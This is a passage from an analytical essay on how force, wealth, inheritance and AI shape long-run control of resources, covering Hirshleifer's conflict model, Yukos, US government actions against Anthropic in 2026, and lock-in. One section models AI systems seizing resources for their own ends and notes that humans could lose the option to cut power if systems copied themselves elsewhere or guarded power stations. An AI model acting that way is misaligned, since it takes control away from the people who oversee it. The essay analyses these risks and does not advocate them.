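The exponent $m$ measures how decisive a difference in effort is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if $m$ is 0.5, 67 per cent if it is 1 and 89 per cent if it is 3. Forts and mountains tend to lower the exponent, because a weak side can hold out behind them. The exponent may be high in a battle between fleets on the open sea. If the sides divide the prize instead of fighting until one has everything, $p_1$ can also stand for the first side's share.

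### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that where force decides who gets what, poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have good reason to fight harder.

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. Each side splits its resources between production and fighting, and what the two sides produce goes into a common pot. In the simplest case the pot is just the sum of their productive efforts. They then divide it by the contest formula, so if they start with 100 units between them, the first side ends with

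$$\frac{F_1^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m}\,(100 - F_1 - F_2).$$

With an exponent of 1 and a pot of size $Y$, the first side does best by adding effort until $F_2\,Y = F_1(F_1+F_2)$, and the second until $F_1\,Y = F_2(F_1+F_2)$. Both conditions hold only if $F_1$ and $F_2$ are equal, and then each must be 25. Neither side's starting wealth appears in these conditions. Each side's best effort depends on the pot and the rival's effort, so both sides put in the same amount, which is a much larger share of the poorer side's wealth.

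If the sides start with 70 and 30, the richer one spends 25 of its 70 on fighting and the poorer one 25 of its 30. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each. They end up equal, but both have less than if they had kept the peace, when even the poorer side could have had 30.

If the two sides start with 90 and 10, the poorer side doesn't have 25 to spend, so it spends all 10. The richer side's best reply is to spend about 21.6, which leaves a pot of 68.4. The poorer side gets just under a third of the pot, about 22, which is more than twice what it started with. The richer side gets about 47.

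The results change a great deal with the exponent.

| Exponent | Final holdings from 70 and 30 | Final holdings from 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 and 33 | 41 and 32 |
| 1 | 25 and 25 | 47 and 22 |
| 3 | 22 and 12 | 62 and 7 |

With an exponent of 3, the side that started with 90 per cent still has 90 per cent at the end, though of a smaller total. The side that started with 70 per cent increases its share only if the exponent is close to 4 or above. If the exponent rises without limit, that side spends slightly more than 30, takes the whole pot of nearly 40, and leaves the poorer side with nothing. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

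The model leaves out much of what protects rich people and rich countries. Everything either side produces can be seized, so the richer side has no safe place to keep its wealth. A unit of effort is equally effective for both sides. They choose once, at the same moment, and no third party can join in the way the Tlaxcalans did in Mexico. The richer side also can't disarm the poorer one first, which is how governments usually deal with armed groups. The two sides never make a deal, though splitting the original 100 units 60 to 40 would leave both far better off than fighting and ending up with 25 each. The paradox is therefore a good reason to doubt that force always favours the rich, but its exact numbers apply to a world without government or diplomacy.

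### How well wealth predicts victory

The most widely used measure of national strength combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, calls the standard measures "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. More elaborate methods also failed before the Gulf War of 1991, when the closest forecast of American casualties was more than double the true number and most forecasts were over ten times too high.

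Biddle argues that how an army uses its troops and weapons matters more than how many it has. Since about 1914, guns have been so deadly that troops who move in the open in large groups do not survive. Armies that cope use what Biddle calls the "modern system". They take cover, spread out, move in small independent units while other units fire to keep the enemy under cover, and hold forces in reserve. An army that can't do this loses its soldiers before its numbers can make a difference. Many states can't, because the methods are complicated and have political and social drawbacks.

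Biddle tests the theory on three operations, three databases and a computer simulation of a Gulf War tank battle. Two of the operations are especially useful because his theory and conventional theories predict opposite results. According to conventional theories, conditions should have favoured the defence almost perfectly when the Germans attacked in March 1918, and should have favoured the attack when the Allies attacked in Normandy in July 1944. Biddle's theory predicted that the German attack would succeed and the Allied attack would fail, which was much closer to what happened. However, two operations are very few, and the statistical tests had to rely on indirect measures because no existing database recorded how armies fought.

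Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, argues that wealth is the main explanation for how well armies fight, if we consider a country's level of development and not only its size. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. Once Beckley allowed for development, differences in culture and education no longer mattered, and democracies seemed to fight worse than other states. Biddle and Beckley could both be right if rich countries find the modern system easier to learn. But a poor country with enough soldiers can lose more of them than its enemy and still win. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) names the American defeat in Vietnam as the most obvious counterexample, and reports that Beckley considers it the exception that proves the rule.

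In 2018 Beckley extended the argument from battles to wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. Gross measures such as total output count everything a country has, while net measures subtract what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley used total output multiplied by output per person as a rough net measure, and found that it predicted the winners more accurately than gross measures.

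The correction can be large. In Maddison's estimates for 1820, China's total output was six times Britain's, but its lead shrinks to about two to one on the net measure because its output per person was only about a third of Britain's. Net wealth is a better proxy for military strength than gross wealth, but it leaves out factors such as steamships. It still puts China ahead, though Britain won the First Opium War, which began 19 years later.

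Bad government can make a country both poor and weak, so none of these comparisons shows that money itself wins conflicts. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, avoid this problem by studying changes in world commodity prices, which the countries in a dispute mostly can't control. If the price of oil rises, for example, an oil exporter suddenly has more to spend than an opponent that imports oil. Libya won a war against Chad around 1980, when oil prices were high, and lost another in 1987, after they had collapsed.

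Across 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013, a windfall worth 10 per cent of a country's GDP, relative to its opponent's, raised its chance of winning instead of drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of a windfall went into military spending, so if money helps only by paying for armed forces, extra military spending worth 10 per cent of GDP would raise the chance by 32 points. Countries in conflict spent an average of about 5 per cent of GDP on their armed forces, so an increase that large would triple their military budgets, and the effect might well fade long before that.

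Only 1.4 per cent of the disputes were full-scale wars. Most were clashes, seizures, blockades or shows of force, and a country that backs down over a border post loses much less than one that falls to an invader. Federle and colleagues provide good evidence that money helps states get their way in limited confrontations, but we can't tell from it how far money would help in a fight for survival.

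### How weaker sides win

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He found that the weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of them, and that its success rate rose from about one war in eight before 1850 to more than half after 1950.

The ratio makes these victories sound more surprising than they are. Arreguín-Toft multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A country with just over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent therefore counts as five times as strong. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side.

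The political scientist Andrew Mack offered an earlier explanation. He argued that the weaker side is usually fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so as the war drags on, the stronger side's public or ruling elite loses patience and forces its leaders to stop. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this happens, but objects that strong states sometimes care intensely about small wars, and that Mack's theory can't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others don't.

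In Arreguín-Toft's own theory, the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's forces, while indirect ones, such as guerrilla warfare and attacks on civilians, aim to break the enemy's will. If both sides use the same kind, the stronger side's advantage should bring it a quick victory. If they use different kinds, the war should last longer and favour the weaker side. Stronger sides did win 76 per cent of the wars in which both used the same approach, while weaker sides won 63 per cent of the others. The wars with different approaches also lasted longer, at 4.9 years on average against 2.7.

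The theory explains fewer of these victories than the percentages suggest. Arreguín-Toft's later book, which has almost the same percentages, covers 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and only 22 in which they used different ones, according to a 2013 reading note from the French Ministry of Defence. Weaker sides therefore won about 35 wars with the same approach and 14 with different ones, so most of their victories came in wars they should have lost according to the theory. The spread of guerrilla warfare can't explain much of the trend either. The proportion of conflicts with different approaches rose from 6 per cent in the early nineteenth century to 22 per cent after 1950, which at these success rates would raise the weaker side's share of victories by only about seven percentage points. Decolonisation, modern small arms and foreign help may explain more of the trend.

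The weaker side rarely gains any control over the stronger one by winning a war of this kind. North Vietnam achieved its aims in Vietnam but gained no control over the United States. These wars are evidence that great resources may not be enough to control people who are determined to resist, but they provide little evidence about whether a weak party could take control of a strong one.

### States that override owners

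Private owners almost never use force against a state. In the contest formula, a side that uses no force gets nothing, however rich it is. Owners keep their property because the state chooses to respect it. Governments usually do so because they want taxes and investment, and because courts and voters may punish them if they don't.

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. He controlled the oil company Yukos and had been funding opposition parties. That October, armed agents arrested him at a Siberian airport. The tax authorities then sent Yukos bills for more than $20 billion, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main production unit. An obscure company bought the unit for about $9.4 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that company. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had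 set out to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the company's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

Khodorkovsky had tried to turn money into political influence, which probably helped provoke the seizure. An owner who seems to threaten the people who control the police may be less safe than a poorer one who does not.

States can also take away an owner's control without taking ownership, as the American government did twice to Anthropic in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic still owned them but could not sell access to them until 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order that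 month had called for a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the government.

The other case began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

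In August a federal court in California had already ruled the other way on a parallel designation made under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic has considerable power: it could pay for good lawyers, it won in one court, and its models were back on sale within three weeks. Yukos also had good lawyers, but Russian courts gave it no protection. The influence wealth brings in a dispute with a government therefore depends heavily on whether the government obeys its own courts. Even when it does, officials can act in a day while judges may take months, and that delay matters in an industry where companies replace their best models several times a year.

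### If AI systems supplied the force

Governments can override owners because soldiers and police carry out their orders. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the fighting and policing, whoever controlled them would no longer need thousands of people to follow orders.

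Money would also buy force more directly. A billionaire today can't easily raise an army, because soldiers take years to train, have their own loyalties and mostly answer to a state. Someone who owned factories and enough computing power might be able to build an army of machines. But governments would have strong reason to prevent this and would start with far more weapons, so it is more likely that the states with the most computing power would gain power relative to other states and their own citizens.

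AI might make it harder for weaker sides to outlast stronger ones. If Mack is right, strong states give up on small wars largely because the public tires of the losses, and a war fought with machines would kill fewer of their citizens. But cheap drones with good software could also help guerrillas, much as imported rifles helped Ethiopia. AI could also change how much military skill matters. If skill in using forces separates strong armies from weak ones of the same size, and anyone can buy that skill as software, then the numbers of drones, chips and power stations would decide more wars than they do now. Skill would matter more than it does now if one side's software stayed much better than everyone else's.

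A state that depended on such software would also depend on the people who made it. The appeals court in the Anthropic case accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The worry is reasonable whether or not the designation was justified, because a developer that could alter or switch off an army's AI systems would have some control over the force that protects or threatens its own property. Even if the developer had no access, the systems might still not do what the army wants.

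AI systems might also use force for their own ends. Suppose they hold a tenth of a unit in Hirshleifer's model and everyone else holds 99.9 units. With an exponent of 1, they would end up with about 3 units, thirty times what they started with, because the others would not gain by spending more than about 3 units to guard against so small a rival. With an exponent of 3, which makes conflict more decisive, they would end up with only a quarter of a unit. If each unit of their effort were ten times as effective as a human one, they would get about 9 units with an exponent of 1 and 1.4 with an exponent of 3. A lead in capability therefore multiplies a small party's gains more when conflict is more decisive, although the party still ends up with less.

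None of this could happen while people can cut the power to the computers. They would lose that option if the systems had copied themselves elsewhere, or if AI systems also guarded the power station and refused to let anyone in.

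## How long control of resources lasts

An owner whom no government or army ever robs still has to keep a fortune together for a long time if it is to shape the distant future. Compound growth makes this look easy. Suppose Charlotte owns 1 per cent of all wealth, and her wealth grows at 7 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 4. The ratio of her wealth to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.07/1.04 each year, so she owns half of everything after

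$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.07/1.04)} \approx 162 \text{ years}.$$

If she started with a millionth of the world's wealth, she would need about 486 years to own half of it. A family that held that share in 1427 and kept up this lead would have owned half by about 1913. No family has come close, so fortunes must lose wealth along the way.

A wealth tax, her own spending, or dividing the money among heirs would cancel Charlotte's gain if it reduced her growth by three percentage points a year. Over a generation of 30 years, her faster growth multiplies her wealth relative to everyone else's by about 2.3. If she splits it equally among two or three children, each gets roughly the share of the world's wealth that she began with. The family as a whole still gains, but after five generations of two children each, its wealth is split among 32 people who may want quite different things.

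### Florentine families over six centuries

Florence surveyed the property and occupations of its households in 1427. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, looked for the same surnames in the city's tax records for 2011. They matched about 800 surnames, now held by about 52,000 taxpayers. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5 per cent more than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12 per cent. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 per cent of the reassignments produced links as strong as the real ones.

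Very little of the original advantage survives, though it is remarkable that any does. The estimates for wealth imply that if one family was a hundred times as rich as another in 1427, its descendants are now only about 10 to 15 per cent richer than the other's.

A shared surname doesn't prove descent, and newcomers to Florence who happened to have an old Florentine name probably make the measured link weaker than the true one. The data also leave out families that died out or moved away. Fewer than half of the 1427 surnames have a match, partly because privacy rules hid names with five or fewer taxpayers. Several tests by Barone and Mocetti suggest that these gaps don't explain the result, but the tests can't rule that out.

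### How fast an advantage fades

Small differences in the fraction of an advantage that each generation inherits lead to very large differences over centuries. The table shows the proportion of an initial advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, that remains if each generation inherits a fixed fraction of the previous generation's advantage.

| Fraction passed on each generation | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations |
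|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.000001% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.85 | 44% | 4% |

If a family is ten times as rich as the average, its descendants five generations later will be about 2 per cent richer than average based on the first row, and 73 per cent richer based on the second.

Studies that compare parents' earnings with their children's in fairly unequal rich countries typically find a figure of 0.4. The economic historian Gregory Clark argues in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that the true figure is around 0.75 and hardly varies across countries and centuries. Clark followed rare surnames through records of wealth, education and elite occupations, going back to 1300 in England. He reasons that one person's income is a poor guide to their family's underlying status, because income also depends on luck and choice of career. A banker's daughter who becomes a poet has a low income, but her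 children may do well. Averaging over everyone with the same rare surname removes most of this noise.

Both figures could be correct as measures of different things. If families pass on 0.75 of their underlying status, and status accounts for about half the variation in income, then parents' and children's incomes will have a correlation of about 0.4. A high earner's family would, on average, lose nearly half of the income advantage at once, because that part was luck, and the rest would fade slowly. About an eighth of the advantage would remain after five generations, compared with the 1 per cent that the usual method predicts.

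Critics doubt Clark's estimate of 0.75. Raj Chetty and colleagues object that people with distinctive surnames often belong to a particular ethnic or social group, so Clark may have measured how slowly groups converge rather than how slowly individual families do. Sebastian Braun and Jan Stuhler found that status in German families persisted more than comparisons of parents and children suggest, but less than Clark claims, and that the rate changed over time. Kelly Vosters combined several measures of status for American families, which should have reduced the noise, but the estimate of persistence hardly rose.

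Chetty's objection applies less to the Florence study because Barone and Mocetti used common surnames as well as rare ones. Their estimate for earnings is about 0.04 over roughly 20 generations, which would require a fraction of 0.85 in every generation, even higher than Clark's. They think families moved up and down much less in the fifteenth century than they do now, and that grandparents may directly affect their grandchildren's prospects. If the first explanation is right, advantages held today will fade faster than those in Florence did.

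### Families that lost everything

Revolutions and wars can show whether status persists because of wealth. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied the grandchildren of China's pre-1949 elite. The communists took the landlords' land, and later closed schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution. The next generation had little or no advantage. Yet the grandchildren now earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have more schooling. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to values and skills that parents taught at home, and to surviving networks of relatives.

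Something similar happened after the American Civil War. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, by Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021), compares white southern households that were equally rich in 1860. Those that had held more of their wealth in enslaved people were much poorer than the rest by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons completely by 1940. Marriages and connections to other elite families seem to have mattered more than skills in this recovery.

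So families can pass on an advantage without passing on any property, and some of the persistence in Florence may have little to do with inherited money. For AI, this suggests that confiscating a capable agent's wealth might only delay it, if it kept its abilities and allies. But a high income is not the same as control, since the grandchildren of Chinese landlords earn more than their neighbours while the party that dispossessed their families still governs the country.

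### Endowments and ideas

Some owners try to control the future directly, by leaving money for a fixed purpose. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young tradesmen over two centuries. He expected each fund to earn 5 per cent interest and, after a large payment to its city halfway through, to end with over £4 million, about $18 million at the exchange rate of the time. In 1990 Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's just over $2 million, and prices had risen more than tenfold since his death. Lending to young tradesmen had declined long before then, because few still started out the way tradesmen had in Franklin's day.

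Later authorities can also overrule a donor. Wealthy people in medieval England endowed foundations where priests would pray for their souls for ever, but in 1547 a Protestant parliament abolished more than 2,000 of them. The merchant Stephen Girard left his fortune to a Philadelphia school for "poor, white, male" orphans, and in 1968 a federal court ordered it to admit black children. Trustees may also drift away from the founder's views without outside pressure. Henry Ford's grandson resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it.

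Some endowments do last. Merton College, Oxford, has taught students since 1264, though it now admits women and people of any religion or none. It has probably survived partly because it could change, but that also means its founder has less influence over it.

Ideas have often lasted longer than fortunes, and many of the people who developed them had little money. Karl Marx lived largely on gifts from Friedrich Engels, a partner in a Manchester cotton firm. In 1983, a century after Marx died, governments that professed his ideas ruled about a third of humanity. Within ten years most of them had fallen or turned to markets. The founders of Christianity and Buddhism also owned very little, and their followers later acquired land and armies. In these cases influence came before resources, the reverse of the order in the argument about AI. An AI system that millions of people consult might likewise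 change their beliefs without owning anything.

However, nearly all ideas fail to spread, and we remember the exceptions. We also remember the constitutions that last. The American one has been in force since 1789, but *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) estimates that a typical national constitution lasts only 19 years. Even when ideas spread, their authors tend to lose control over how they are used. Marx died before the Soviet Union existed, and people still argue about what he would have thought of it.

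### Why machine labour might stop the leaks

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, asks why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had so little predictable effect on the world today. In a naive model, whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources later produce. People who spend lose share to people who invest, as in the markets where survival depended on patience. Eventually patient investors own nearly everything, and their shares stop changing. In this model, someone who received a windfall of 1 per cent of the world's resources could keep that share for a very long time.

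Christiano thinks the model fails mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Parents can't reliably pass on their values. Most income goes to workers, so someone with 1 per cent of the capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income. Governments tax and redistribute that income. Owners also die, and their heirs or managers want slightly different things.

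The effect of wages is easy to calculate. Suppose Charlotte lives only on her capital, everyone saves the same fraction of their income, and capital receives a fraction $a$ of all income. If the world's capital grows at a rate $g$, hers grows only at $ag$, so her share of it changes at the rate

$$-(1-a)\,g.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and growth of 3 per cent a year, her share shrinks by 2.1 per cent a year and halves in 33 years. To keep her share constant, she would have to save more than three times as large a fraction of her income as other people do.

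Christiano argues that machine intelligence could prevent each of these losses. Owners could choose the values of the machines they build. Someone with 1 per cent of the resources would own 1 per cent of the machine workers, and so receive 1 per cent of the income from labour. If machines won political representation, those that shared her values could defend her property against redistribution. A machine that shared her values exactly could manage her wealth indefinitely after her death.

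The argument about politics is the least convincing of these. Voters have little reason to give the vote to machines that would use it to protect their owners, and until the machines could vote, voters could still tax the owners. The arguments about values and managers assume that owners can make machines want exactly what the owners want, which developers can't yet do reliably. If that fails, the wealth could end up serving the machines' own aims. This might happen when owners delegate decisions they can no longer check. Christiano recognises that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition, and calls the whole argument plausible but far from certain.

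The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think this was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. Extra hammers are worth little without enough hands to use them, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, accumulating capital no longer has these effects. Poor but talented founders would also no longer make fortunes from new firms, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody already owned.

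On this account, long-term control of resources would go to people who start out rich, save nearly everything, take roughly as much risk as the Kelly rule recommends, and can bind their heirs to do the same. Legal limits on old fortunes might also have less effect. American foundations, for example, generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that countries would have to coordinate it because owners could build their robot factories elsewhere. If an owner had equal investments in two countries and put all new money into the one with lower taxes, their investments there would double in about a decade at returns of 5 per cent, but within a year at 100 per cent.

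### Objections from economists and others

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but calls a share of 100 per cent a knife-edge case, because it would require either that people have no advantage over machines at any task or that capital keeps growing without limit. Capital stops growing once the return on another machine no longer covers its depreciation and the return savers want for waiting. That could happen if land or energy ran short. Fast progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, and Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year.

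Under the formula above, Charlotte's share would still shrink if capital received 70 per cent of income instead of 30, and it would shrink faster in a fast-growing economy. With growth of 30 per cent a year, it would halve in under eight years, provided that workers saved the same fraction of their income as she did. Owners can therefore keep their shares permanently only if capital receives very nearly all income or they save much more than everyone else.

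People might also go on paying for things that only humans can provide, such as live music. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such things could keep labour's share of income high, because people value extra machine-made goods less when they already have plenty. Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because beaches and other natural resources will also stay scarce, rivals will keep spending on weapons and lawyers, and an evening at a human concert takes time away from machine-made entertainment that may be far better.

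A more basic objection is that human owners might not keep their property. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks two of their unstated premises are implausible. One is that people remain the main owners of capital, and the other is that everyone respects property rights for ever, even over whole galaxies. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will invest it better than people do and end up with nearly all of it. If they are not allowed to, it is unclear why systems that run the economy and the army would go on honouring human claims. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such a claim to waving an index card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

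A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay explained how people could lose their share without theft. In the market model, David could protect himself from Charlotte by buying an index fund. But fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that no index includes yet, and AI systems would recognise them first. This is more plausible now that private companies, which most savers can't invest in, have grown from 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent.

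If Christiano is right that shares of resources become fixed, greater intelligence brings control only to agents who gain resources before then. If the objection about new kinds of capital is right, shares keep moving towards whoever understands the new economy best, and early ownership gives humans little protection.

### Lock-in

The claims about the longest-lasting control concern *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

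Such an institution would first have to preserve a record of its values. A text is a poor record, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about genetic engineering. A stored AI mind could answer new questions, and copying would protect it from decay. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five.

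The institution would also need staff whose aims never change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, have them monitor one another, and run an unaltered early version to judge hard cases. Finally, it would need enough power to stop anyone else from building a rival. They assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument covers how long control could last but not how anyone would gain it.

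Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that values can be kept from drifting than that they can be stored. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that large software systems grow fragile as people adapt them to new conditions, and that minds made of software probably would too. Resetting them would help, but learning what had changed since could alter a reset mind's values. An institution could avoid this problem by banning new ideas and technology, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that values could last in a stagnant society on Earth. Such a society would be safe only if it had no competitors on Earth or any other planet.

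Removing one cause of instability may not make control last much longer. Authoritarian governments often change course when a leader dies, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that this is possible.

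Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of that case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues argue in much more detail about whether lock-in is feasible, but they say little about how likely it is. They accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution that even its founders could never change.

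In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why lasting control of resources might arise without much planning. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. During those years, courts and parliaments would still work at their usual pace, but people would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions about who controls the most capable AI, what rights digital minds have and who may claim resources in space.

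Faster growth would also let a fortune overtake the rest of the economy sooner. If Charlotte's wealth grew at 70 per cent a year and everyone else's at 40, she would own half of all wealth after about 24 years instead of 162. She would probably still be alive, so her fortune would not yet have been divided among heirs. Taxes and elections might still limit it if governments acted within those 24 years. But the forecast of faster growth depends on AI speeding up physical work as well as thought, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments.

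Early divisions of new territory do not always last either. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly found lands outside Europe between them. The treaty is partly why Brazilians speak Portuguese. But England, France and the Netherlands never accepted it, and once they had enough ships they took much of North America and the Caribbean. A claim to the asteroids would have the same weakness unless its holder could keep latecomers from reaching them.
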